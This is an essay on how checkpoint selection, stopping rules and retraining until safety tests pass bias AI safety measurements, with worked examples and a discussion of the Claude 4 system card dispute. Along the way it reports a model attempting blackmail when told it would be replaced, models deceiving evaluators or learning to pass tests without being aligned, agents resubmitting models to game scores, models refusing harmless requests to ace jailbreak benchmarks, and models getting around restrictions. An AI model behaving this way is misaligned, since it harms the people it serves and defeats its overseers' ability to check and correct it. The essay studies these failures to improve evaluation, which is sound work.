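SIREN uses soft weights because, when two candidates are almost tied, a tiny change in the data can switch the winner, which makes ordinary intervals unreliable. In a controlled test near such ties, intervals for a strict choice of the winner contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft weights. A developer can use SIREN to learn how well a tuning procedure works, but it doesn't estimate the violation rate of a single checkpoint, which a developer needs before releasing one.

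### From capability scores to safety scores

All four works measured capability, as accuracy in mathematics, classification, search or examination questions. None measured how often a model behaves unsafely, so applying their results to safety scores is an inference. Choosing the lowest reading creates bias by the same arithmetic whatever the readings measure, but the size of the bias could be quite different for safety scores.

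Violation rates are often close to zero, where small errors matter more. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 2% and the team tests each on 500 fresh prompts, the lowest measured rate averages 0.93%. This is only about one percentage point too low, but it is less than half the true rate. The case for keeping the last checkpoint is also weaker for safety than for mathematical accuracy. Accuracy held up well enough at the end of the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, but safety can deteriorate late in training, as it did in the DeepSeek run.

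The main score in *SafeBranch* is the share of household tasks that an agent completes both successfully and safely. Training raised this from 3.1% to 28.1%, or from one task to nine on the 32-task test. The standard error of the higher figure is about 8 percentage points. If the team chose the reported checkpoint because its one training run peaked at step 90, the 28.1% is probably somewhat too high.

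Selection is unlikely to explain an increase of eight tasks. The trained agent's score also rose from 5.1% to 35.5% and from 4.8% to 46.9% on two altered versions of the benchmark. These results are more convincing, provided that they played no part in choosing the checkpoint. The evidence for an advantage over simpler training is weaker. An agent trained only to imitate safe behaviour completed seven of the 32 tasks safely, and choosing a checkpoint on the same 32 tasks could easily produce a lead of two. The imitating agent scored 34.7% and 43.4% on the altered versions, so the lead was small there too.

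### Remedies and their costs

The table applies several remedies to the earlier example, in which the true rates of 20 checkpoints vary around 10% and each checkpoint gets 400 prompts.

| What the team does | True rate of the released checkpoint | Average reported rate | Change in prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the lowest reading | 8.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Retests the chosen checkpoint on 400 fresh prompts | 8.0% | 8.0% | +400 |
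| Chooses on 200 prompts and reports the other 200 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Shrinks the lowest reading halfway to the average | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Keeps the last checkpoint and tests only that | 10.0% | 10.0% | −7,600 |

Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts is the simplest remedy. It corrects the reported rate without a model of how the checkpoints differ, and the 400 extra tests add only 5% to the total number of tests. Finding 400 new prompts of the same kind is harder, and they are no longer fresh once the team uses them to choose another checkpoint. A fresh test also doesn't improve the choice of checkpoint.

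Small fresh tests can still be useful. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 unseen questions, which took 128 evaluations, compared with 1,280 for the loop. With a selection set of 16 questions, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error would be far too large for a 2% safety limit, so a safety team would need a much bigger test.

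Splitting the existing prompts avoids having to find new ones, but the choice is less reliable because it uses 200 prompts instead of 400, and the reported rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Hu and Tang tried a version of this in their loops, choosing on half the selection set and accepting a change only if the other half confirmed it. With 16 questions, these loops ended 1.6 points below those that accepted any improvement, though the difference could be due to chance. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried reliably improved the final result.

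Shrinkage moves the best reading towards the average, using the same formula that earlier predicted the result of a retest. The team compares the variance of its readings, here 4.5 squared points, with the 2.25 that chance error should produce. Half the variance is then real, so the team keeps half of the chosen checkpoint's 4-point advantage and reports 8%. This needs no new tests, but it depends on a good estimate of the real variation, which is hard to get from a few checkpoints. If the violation rate falls during training, the team should shrink towards a fitted curve instead of the average of the whole run. Shrinkage also can't detect an error that all the checkpoints share. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, it reduced the average overstatement from 10.8 to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. It corrected too much in some settings and too little in others.

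Deciding in advance to keep the last checkpoint removes the selection. In the table this lowers real safety by 2 points, because the example assumes the checkpoints differ enough for choosing to help. Chang and colleagues found no clear loss in their runs. The team could also use the 7,600 prompts it saves for a single large test of the final model, and keep the earlier checkpoints in case that model fails. Whether it can then choose one of them without further bias depends on how it retests them.

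When the true rate changes slowly, averaging neighbouring readings makes the team less likely to choose a checkpoint because of one lucky result. For the unchanging 10% model with 100 fresh prompts per checkpoint, averaging each reading with those on either side reduces the standard error from 3 to 1.7 points. The lowest average is then at most about 3.2 points too low, compared with 5.6 for the lowest single reading. But the average describes three models, only one of which the team will release, and it blurs a sudden deterioration like the one in the DeepSeek run. Averaging also does not remove any error from prompts that all three share.

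### Stopping on a proxy

These remedies deal with noise, but they don't help if the score measures the wrong thing, as Chang and colleagues' results for loss suggest. With 32 validation examples, the mathematics models chosen by loss scored 0.75 points below the last checkpoint, and with about 310 they scored 0.70 points below it. The extra data made little difference because models with low loss didn't reliably have high accuracy.

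A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. Stopping training based on a proxy can go wrong even when the proxy is measured almost exactly. In an invented example, a team trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Its gate measure, the score that decides when to stop, counts a violation only if the answer contains no apology or refusal phrase. The model quickly learns to use such phrases. It also gradually learns to apologise and then help anyway, which the gate measure counts as safe.

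| Checkpoint | Gate measure | Apologises, then helps | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 13% | 13.5% |

The team tests each checkpoint on 10,000 fresh prompts and stops training when the gate measure falls below 1.5%. The standard error at checkpoint 5 is only 0.1 points, so almost every run stops there, with a true rate of 11%. The model was safest at checkpoint 3, so training overshot by two checkpoints, and almost none of that overshoot was due to chance.

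A fresh test using the same gate measure would confirm the 1% result. Tightening the limit to 0.75% would make matters worse, since the run would then almost always continue to checkpoint 6. Finishing the run and choosing the lowest score would also select checkpoint 6. A loose limit of 5% would have stopped the run at the right checkpoint, but the team couldn't have known this from the gate measure.

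The true rate keeps falling as long as the violations the gate measure detects fall faster than the hidden ones rise, so overshoot isn't inevitable. If the hidden violations had stayed at 2% from checkpoint 2 onwards, the strictest limit would have given the safest model. The team needs a second measure to tell these cases apart, such as a person reading a sample of the answers at each checkpoint. Reading 200 answers at checkpoint 5 would find about 20 that apologise and then help.

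Something similar happens with capability scores. Verma describes a search agent whose reward, the score that training tries to raise, climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. A rule to stop training only once the reward was high enough would have kept that run going as the agent got worse.

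## Retraining until the safety tests pass

A developer whose model fails a safety test can also train another model and test that one. The strength of an eventual pass as evidence of safety depends on how the developer reached it.

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend even when nobody is checking. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

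One strategy is to use the test only after training. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model on it and tests the result. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. The probability that an attempt produces an aligned model that passes is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The probability that it produces a misaligned model that passes is 0.9 × 0.1, also 9%. So 18% of attempts pass, half of the passing models are aligned, and the first pass takes an average of 5.6 attempts (1/0.18).

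The other strategy is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. Suppose the test is so easy to evade that a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass. Training will probably find that change before the much larger one that would make the model aligned. Nearly every model then passes, but only about 10% of them are aligned, the same share as with no test.

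The 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how training behaves and could be wrong for a particular test. The figures differ because discarding models that fail removes most of the misaligned ones and leaves the rest unchanged, while training against the test changes misaligned models until the test can't detect them.

### Fresh attempts and altered ones

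In earlier sections, repeated testing made a pass less trustworthy. It doesn't here, because each attempt is a new model from a new idea. The probability that the first pass comes on attempt n and the model is aligned is

0.82^(n − 1) × 0.09,

and the probability that it comes on attempt n and the model is misaligned is exactly the same. The earlier failures multiply both by the same factor, so a model that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first.

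Now suppose the developer keeps the first model and alters it slightly after each failure, perhaps by adding a few training examples. The alteration doesn't affect whether the model is aligned, but it gives the model a new, independent chance of passing the test. An aligned model first passes on attempt n with probability 0.1^(n − 1) × 0.9, and a misaligned one with probability 0.9^(n − 1) × 0.1. The same probabilities apply when an unchanged model retakes a noisy test.

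| Attempt on which the model passed | Aligned, if each attempt is a fresh idea | Aligned, if each attempt alters the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Any of the first 20 | 50% | 11% |

90% of aligned models pass the safety tests on the first attempt, so models that need several attempts are nearly all misaligned. With 20 attempts allowed, 88% of misaligned models eventually pass.

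Changes aimed at the failure are even worse than untargeted ones if they affect only the test result. If the developer studies the failed answers and makes a change that gives aligned and misaligned models alike a 50% chance of passing next time, only 16% of the models that pass within two attempts are aligned, compared with 37% for untargeted changes. Developers study failed answers to find the cause and fix the model, and they may succeed, but the test result alone doesn't show whether they have.

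Most real development falls between these cases. Developers use test scores from earlier ideas to choose the next ones, and they often look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first pass. This can fit the ideas to the test, but usually much more slowly than training on the test does.

Even with fresh ideas, the passing score itself is still too favourable on average, like the reading that ends a training run.

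### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that each idea independently has a 10% chance of working. But ideas from the same research community or company are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the developer's ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average success rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is now evidence that none of the ideas work, so the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to 34% if the first pass comes on the sixth attempt and 19% if it comes on the eleventh. A developer who keeps going until a model passes ends up with an aligned one 35% of the time.

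With correlated ideas, the number of attempts matters again, but for a different reason than with an altered model. The test is as good as before, but the developer has learned something about the list from the failures. A developer with a good test and several inexpensive runs may do better to use the runs to identify and drop bad ideas than to draw ideas at random until one passes. Testing helps least if all the ideas work or none do.

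The base rate could also be much lower than 10%. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining tests can help. At the same base rate, a model that passes three tests that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, has an 88% chance of being aligned. But the developer would need about 120 training runs to get one model that passes all three, and the errors are unlikely to be independent if a misaligned model can recognise all three as tests.

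A more basic objection is that training and testing signals overlap from the start. Ordinary training data include descriptions of good behaviour and possibly examples of the tests themselves, so there is no untouched population of models to sample from. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (chance an aligned model passes / chance a misaligned model passes),

and the way the developer trains affects both terms. Training on a signal usually brings the second term closer to 1, but it might improve the first by more. If penalising failures raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, better than the 50% from discarding failures, and it would take one run instead of 5.6. If the share rose only to 30%, discarding would give the safer model.

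Penalising a model for failing a safety test may have different effects at different stages of training. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a good result, so a penalty at that stage could shape its later behaviour. A strong model could learn to fake the result instead. Some tests also become harmful when developers train on them. If a developer rewards a model for admitting few mistakes, an honest model with minor flaws could score lower than a dishonest one that admits nothing, and discarding the models that fail would then remove the better ones.

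These objections weaken the claim that a developer should never train on a misalignment test. But even when using a test to shape a model is the right choice, the test then provides weaker evidence about that model.

In the original example, if a developer can afford only three training runs, all three models will fail 55% of the time. The developer is then tempted to alter the third model until it passes, which is the strategy in the last column of the table.

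### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describing the models' tests and its decision to release them. The company had tested successive versions throughout fine-tuning, and its specialists passed their findings to the training team, which improved later versions. Some early versions readily took actions such as planning terrorist attacks when instructed to. After several rounds of changes, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, Anthropic considered the problem largely solved.

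A critic argued that this process had an unwritten stopping rule, which was to train until the model passed enough of the tests and then release it. Under such a rule, the released model is guaranteed to pass, so passing is little evidence of whether it is aligned. The model could be deceptive, recognising tests and behaving well during them, or it could have learned to avoid the particular cases in the tests. It could also have passed by luck, when closely related versions would often fail similar tests.

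The critic gave the example of an early snapshot that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it inside or outside Anthropic. Apollo did not test the model that Anthropic released.

People who had worked on the assessment replied with points that support different conclusions. One was that most of the testing was adaptive. Testers and automated systems searched for new inputs that would make the model behave badly, so the model had no fixed set of questions to learn. This is a good answer to the worry about memorised cases but, as the same author accepted, a weaker one to the worry about stopping, because developers can also keep working until their best search no longer finds a problem.

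A round of safety testing that finds no flaws is weak evidence that none remain. Suppose a model has five hidden flaws, each with a 30% chance of turning up in any round. The developers fix whatever they find and stop after the first round that finds nothing. Even if every fix works and causes no new problems, an average of 2.3 flaws remain when they stop. In 17% of cases, the first round finds nothing and all five remain.

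The author also said that the critic's description was accurate for some simpler behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. A violation rate on harmful requests measures that behaviour, so the concession is relevant here.

A second author said that the actual rule was closer to continuing until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining issue was serious enough to delay the launch. The team gave less weight to tests that had already guided training, although it had not deliberately ignored any test until the end. This weighting is right in principle, because a test that can still separate aligned from misaligned models should count for more than one that no longer can. But the team used its judgement to decide how much less weight to give, and a reader of the card can't check that decision.

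Claude Opus 4's results are evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that the developer releases only models with clean safety results. In a fictional scenario, the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of trials even when emails in the scenario said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic released the model and published this result. One author explained that the team had made no targeted attempt to remove the behaviour because it didn't understand the cause, and that training on near-copies of the test would have been too narrow a fix.

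The same author said that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The case for release rested mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the release decision, but it still applies to the alignment results. Other participants replied that a company should have better methods before its models become more capable, and the authors broadly agreed that they needed more rigorous ones.

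The second author replied that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point during its development, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. Early checkpoints are useful evidence of this because nobody selected them for good results. If a deceptive model had an 80% chance of slipping visibly, finding no slips in the checkpoints would cut the odds of deception to a fifth of their earlier value.

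The argument has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows the true chance of a slip, and it would be close to zero for a model that became deceptive only once it could hide its deception. Second, Apollo had found plenty of deception in an early snapshot. Anthropic attributed these findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's severe tendency to follow harmful instructions, and saw no sign of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals in any snapshot. That explanation may be right, but the reassurance then depends on Anthropic's interpretation of the slips rather than on their absence. An Apollo test of the final model would have directly checked that interpretation.

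### Snapshots in a recent system card

System cards still differ in how they treat earlier snapshots. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says all results come from the final snapshot, with its safeguards included, unless otherwise specified. Anthropic also weighs the trend across snapshots when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for catastrophic risk.

This split is sensible. Customers use the final snapshot, so its results are the relevant ones unless they also helped to choose it. Favourable stopping is also less likely to bias trends in dangerous capabilities than trends in alignment. Developers seldom end training because a model has become bad at biology, but they do keep working on a model that lies or helps with attacks.

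The 2025 card went further for these capabilities. Anthropic gave its decision-makers every snapshot's scores because different snapshots had done best in different areas. Relying on the highest scores can overstate the model's capabilities through the winner's curse, but that error is on the side of caution. Relying on the lowest violation rate of any snapshot could instead understate the risk.

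Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. If the audit also guided the training of Opus 5, some of this lead could be adaptation to the audit. In monitoring of internal use, which records behaviour on real tasks, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions at a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5 and not clearly lower. The two results are compatible, since the audit covers many more behaviours and the monitored ones were very rare. But the monitoring deserves some weight in judging whether the improvement extends beyond the audit.

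### A benchmark kept apart from the search

An August 2026 experiment makes this kind of adaptation measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In a process called hill-climbing, they proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and used the resulting scores to choose the next method.

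In each search, the agents tried to improve their models' results on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and their models' results, but never saw the test questions. The researchers also held out one benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

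Scores on the optimised benchmarks rose for all ten problems. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap, while the best sycophancy method closed about 26%. On the held-out benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Searches that optimised only one benchmark did much worse.

| Prompt injection search, optimising one benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
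|---|---|
| The optimised benchmark | 70.9% |
| First unseen benchmark | −11.9% |
| Second unseen benchmark | 2.0% |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model is processing. The method made the model worse on one of the unseen benchmarks, although someone who saw only the first row would think it had removed most of the problem.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks with three larger searches, which together trained and scored 453 methods. Each search optimised a different benchmark. On these benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. When the researchers tested each search's winning method on three benchmarks that the search had not optimised, the average change was close to zero.

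A model can easily do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those they accepted. Some rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. In separate searches with larger models, the researchers also had to reject models that produced babble, which a judge rates as harmless, and models that showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

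The searches fall between the two strategies at the start of this section, because the agents used the scores to choose what to try next but did not train on the test questions. Much of the improvement was real when the searches used several varied benchmarks, but most of it was specific to the benchmark when they used only one.

A further test suggests that the highest scores may add little. For two problems, the researchers tested methods from different positions in the ranking with Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios over several turns of conversation and scores behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

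| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked method already achieved almost all of the improvement, and on deception the top-ranked method did no better. Chen and colleagues warn that eight methods are too few to show whether progress levels off. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. But the pattern is what one would expect if a search first finds real improvements and then increasingly fits its benchmarks.

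Each winning score is the best of about 150, so it is probably somewhat too high, as the researchers say. They classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were attempts to resubmit the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these 26 attempts reached the top three in its search.

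The held-out results are stronger evidence than the optimised ones that a method will work on similar cases. The researchers chose each held-out benchmark to test the same underlying problem in a new setting, and for some problems it was another part of a benchmark that the agents had optimised for. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a method would handle a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet thought to test.

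A held-out benchmark also stops being held out once someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues compared the leading methods' held-out scores and chose the highest-scoring method to test with Petri and on larger models. As they point out, the held-out benchmark became a validation set for that choice, and Petri became the test. The critic of the Claude 4 card had noted a similar problem. If a developer saves a test for the end and the model fails, the developer will probably try to fix the model, and the test then starts to guide development.

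### Charts of released models

Shelving a model that fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is the closest real equivalent to discarding it and starting again. If such decisions rest on reasonably good tests, released models will be safer than the average model that a company trains. But a chart of the released models' scores will then reflect both the release rule and the training.

Suppose a developer trains two kinds of model, with true violation rates of 1% and 4%. It tests each model on 500 prompts and releases those with a measured violation rate of 2% or less. Models with the 1% rate pass 98.7% of the time, and models with the 4% rate pass 1.0% of the time. At first, half of the models have the 4% rate. Later, the developer's training methods get worse, and that share rises to 80%.

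| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average true rate of all models trained | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Share of models released | 50% | 21% |
| Average true rate of released models | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Average reading on the chart | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The chart is almost accurate about the models that customers can use, but it doesn't show that training has become less safe. That change appears in the number of models the developer had to shelve. Unlike a training run that ended early, a shelved model has usually been through the tests, so the developer has the missing results and could publish them.

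The chart would be less accurate if the developer altered failed models and retested them. A successor may be a new model or a repaired version of the one that failed, and a repaired version deserves less trust than a new model that passed the same test. For example, if GPT-6.2 Astra is largely a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed are weaker evidence than its results on a test that the developer did not use in the repair.

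A chart of released models still describes what the public has received, especially if the developer has retested the models on fresh prompts. It can also show a large difference between two released models on a measure that didn't affect their release, though selection will bias the comparison somewhat if that measure is related to the one used to decide release.

Worsening scores on such a chart are more informative than improving ones. Release rules favour models with good scores, so if scores get worse while the test and the rule stay the same, that selection can't be the reason. This is partly why it is credible that Claude Opus 4 had a higher blackmail rate than earlier models, and that Claude Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, as Anthropic found.

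A steady fall in published violation rates could come from safer training, a stricter release rule, more retraining against the same tests, or a larger number of shelved models. Using the rates alone, readers can't distinguish these causes, and the rates are a poor basis for predicting how safe the next model will be before anyone has tested it.

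## Planning evaluations and reporting stops

Most distortions in a safety record are easier to prevent before a run than to correct afterwards. The team starts planning by choosing which quantity to estimate, because different quantities need different data.

| Quantity | What the plan needs |
|---|---|
| True rate of the released checkpoint | A test of that checkpoint on fresh prompts after the stop |
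| Average rate at each step under a recipe | Tests at the same steps in many runs, with some runs continuing past the limit |
| Step at which the true rate falls below the limit | Large, regular tests that go on after the first pass |

The team then writes down the stopping rule, including the measure, the limit, the size of each test and the steps at which it will test. Without a written rule, nobody can calculate how often a bad model would pass.

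Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, set such a rule for a model that plans the path of a self-driving car. Their usual training had eight stages, one for the main network and seven for modules that correct its planned path. They tried a new way of emphasising difficult scenes in the first stage. Before training, they decided to continue to the other seven stages only if the new network at least matched the existing network's score of 87.611 on 497 validation scenes and had a strictly lower safety cost, a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The new network scored 87.534, and its total safety cost was 30, the same as the existing network's. They therefore stopped after the first stage and evaluated only that network.

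The word "strictly" in the rule fixed in advance how to treat a tie in safety cost. An insufficient score triggered the stop, so selection is more likely to have made the last reading too low than too high. On the full test of 12,146 scenes, differences between similar versions had margins of error of about 0.2 to 0.4 points, so a shortfall of 0.08 points on 497 scenes could easily be chance. The shortfall is also a poor guide to how the later stages would have gone, since the existing system's score also dipped, to 87.527, in its second stage and later reached 91.043. Readers can make these judgements only because Ma and colleagues published the rule and the score from every stage.

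### Keeping the gate and the held-out evaluation apart

Before the run, the team should choose both the gate measure and a held-out evaluation whose results aren't used for training, stopping or selection. The held-out evaluation should use fresh prompts and a different way of judging answers, since fresh prompts alone wouldn't have exposed the model that learned to apologise and then help.

A reworded prompt is not independent of the original. In the mathematics runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the validation sets of about 310 examples came from 228 to 244 original questions, because some examples were variants of the same question. They divided the data by original question, so that no question appeared in both training and validation. A safety team can likewise keep every rewording of a harmful request in the same set.

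A safety team can save the stopped checkpoint and record its identity before anyone opens the held-out prompts. Chang and colleagues followed a similar order in their later experiment on common-sense questions, where they finished choosing checkpoints before they ran the independent test.

It is hard to keep a test completely separate over a long project. Ma and colleagues disclose that their final system inherited some earlier design choices that drew on results from a small test set. Their final test score is therefore less independent than if they had consulted only validation results.

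### Confirming the stopped checkpoint

After the stop, the team tests the saved checkpoint on fresh prompts and reports this result along with the one that triggered the stop. The table shows how often a model with an unchanging true rate would pass under different requirements. The model gets up to 20 gate tests, each with 100 fresh prompts and a 5% limit. In the last two rows, it gets only one confirmation test, after its first pass.

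| Requirement | True rate 10% | True rate 7% | True rate exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Two consecutive passes | 6% | 75% | over 99% |
| One pass, then at most 50 violations in 1,000 prompts | under one in a million | 0.6% | 54% |
| One pass, then at most 38 violations in 1,000 prompts | under one in a million | 0.001% | 4% |

Requiring two consecutive passes takes little extra effort and removes most false passes by the 10% model. The chance that two neighbouring tests both pass is 0.0576², or 0.33%, and 20 tests contain 19 neighbouring pairs. The rule also helps when the model is improving. In the earlier example, where the true rate falls from 12% by half a point per checkpoint, 95% of runs stopped before the rate reached 5%. Requiring two consecutive passes reduces that to about 45%.

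The rule works this well only if the prompts are new each time. In the earlier example of a model with weak spots on a fifth of prompts, a team that reused the same 100 prompts would still pass about 10% of runs. Readings from consecutive passes also underestimate the violation rate on average, because the team selected both for being low. For the model with a true violation rate of 10%, each reading still averages 4.4%.

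A confirmation test provides that estimate because the team reports its result whatever it is. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about one percentage point for the 10% model. The gate tests use about 1,200 prompts per run on average, so the confirmation test nearly doubles the number of prompts, but the added compute is usually small compared with training.

A confirmation that uses the same 5% limit catches models that are clearly over it, but passes about half of those exactly on it. A team that wants to show the true rate is under 5% should allow at most 38 violations in 1,000 prompts. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass this stricter test about 94% of the time.

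This protection weakens if the team can try again. Suppose that after each failed confirmation the team resumes training, waits for the next gate pass and runs another confirmation on 1,000 new prompts, still allowing at most 38 violations. A model at exactly 5% then has a 42% chance of passing a confirmation within the 20 gate tests, up from 4%. The 10% model still has almost no chance. To keep the total chance of passing a model at exactly 5% below 5%, the team can decide beforehand to run at most three confirmations and allow at most 35 violations in each.

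Reusing the confirmation prompts can cause more bias. A model with a 10% violation rate produces about 100 violations on 1,000 prompts. If the team studies those answers and trains the model to answer 60 of those prompts safely, without changing its behaviour on others, the next reading on the same set will be about 4%, although the true rate will still be about 10%. The next confirmation therefore needs a new set of prompts. A developer who expects several attempts can prepare several sets in advance and leave each one unopened until it is needed.

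### When to test

The timing of tests can distort a record even if the team never stops early. Suppose a run lasts 5,000 steps, with a true rate of 2% for 4,000 of them and 10% for a bad stretch of 1,000. Each test is large enough to make chance error negligible. A team that tests every 100 steps gets 40 readings of 2% and 10 readings of 10%, which correctly average 3.6%. If the team instead tests every 20 steps during the bad stretch because the model looks worrying, it gets 50 readings of 10%, and the average rises to 6.4%.

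When tests are small, testing more often also gives a bad model more chances to pass, so the same schedule can make the average reading too high and the lowest reading too low.

Medical researchers have this problem with records from ordinary care, because patients tend to see doctors more often when they are ill. According to *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, common methods such as mixed models give biased results if the frequency of visits is related to the outcome. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, since some patients are too ill to visit, as *Intercept Estimation of Semi‐Parametric Joint Models in the Context of Longitudinal Data* points out. Similarly, a training team might skip scheduled tests while repairing a broken run.

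The effect can be large. *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data* (Lokku, Lim and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of Kenyan mothers with HIV in which the estimated prevalence of pneumonia fell from 2.89% to 1.48% once the analysts accounted for visit times. In a trial of help for homeless people, the group with a case manager seemed to spend 0.71% more days homeless than the group receiving standard care. After the correction, it spent 1.64% fewer.

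The usual correction is inverse-intensity weighting, which applies inverse-probability weighting to measurement times. A reading counts for less if it comes from a period of frequent testing. In the example, each reading from the bad stretch gets a weight of one fifth, so the 50 readings count as 10 and the average returns to 3.6%. When analysts don't know the weights in advance, they estimate them from the record by modeling how often visits occur given the patient's history, as *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* describes.

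| How the team decides when to test | Effect on the average reading | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | None, but tests can miss short episodes | Test more often |
| A written rule based on recorded results | Over-represents some periods | Weights calculated from the rule |
| Judgement based on recorded results | Over-represents some periods | Weights estimated from the record |
| Worries that nobody recorded | Unknown | A range of assumptions |

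Lokku and colleagues make a similar distinction between fixed visits, visits that depend on recorded history, visits scheduled by a physician and visits chosen by the patient. A physician's scheduling decisions cause no lasting problem if the chart contains everything they were based on. Patients' reasons are often missing from the record. Analysts can use the record to check whether earlier results predict the timing of visits, but not whether unrecorded reasons also matter. For cases where they might, *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* (2023) develops a sensitivity analysis for the remaining link between timing and outcome.

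For a training team, the simplest arrangement is to test on a fixed schedule and add tests whenever something looks wrong. The extra tests matter for safety because a fixed schedule can miss a sudden change. If the team labels them as unscheduled, it can use every reading to find the problem and only the scheduled ones to calculate the average. In the example, 10 of the 50 tests in the bad stretch were scheduled, and counting only those 10 from that stretch gives an average of 3.6% without weights.

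A team that has finished its runs can check how irregularly it tested them. Lokku and colleagues divide the study period into intervals and count the patients with no visits, one visit or several in each. In one study, children with lupus were supposed to attend at least every six months. On average, 39% attended once in a six-month interval, 39% more than once and 22% not at all. For training runs, the intervals could be blocks of 100 steps. If many runs have several tests in a block while others have none, a simple average of the readings is probably unsafe to use.

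### Continuing some runs past the limit

Letting a randomly chosen share of runs continue past the stopping point shows what happens later, because those runs differ only by chance from the runs that stop. A fixed schedule provides no data after its last checkpoint, and weighting can't make up for the missing data if every run ends when it meets the limit.

Suppose 50 runs meet the limit and the team draws 10 of them at random to finish. If 20% of all such runs would relapse, the 10 have an 89% chance of including at least one relapse. If none of the 10 relapses, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of such runs would relapse. A sample of 10 would probably reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one.

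The team should randomly choose which runs to continue and record each run's probability of being chosen. Engineers asked to pick 10 runs might choose the most promising ones, and nobody could then say which other runs those 10 represent. The probabilities can differ between groups of runs, as long as none is zero. For example, a team might continue half of the runs that barely met the limit and a tenth of those that met it easily, giving them weights of 2 and 10.

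Medicine has a close parallel to a favourable stop. Stefan and Pullenayegum (2026), in *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data*, mention a patient who recovers so well that a doctor says there is no need to return. They multiply two weights, one for the timing of visits and one for the chance that the patient is still in the study. For example, if a run is being tested at five times the usual frequency when a reading is taken, the reading's timing weight is one fifth. If the run had a one in five chance of continuing to that point, the reading's second weight is 5. The product is 1, so the reading counts once.

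Their simulations show why the share that continues shouldn't be too small. With 200 patients, when 20% left for reasons weakly related to their outcomes, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. When 80% left for reasons strongly related to their outcomes, the intervals contained it only 69% of the time. Repeatedly resampling the data to calculate the intervals, a more demanding method, raised this to 78%. A training team that sets the probabilities itself doesn't need to estimate them, but its answer would still be imprecise if it relied on a few heavily weighted runs.

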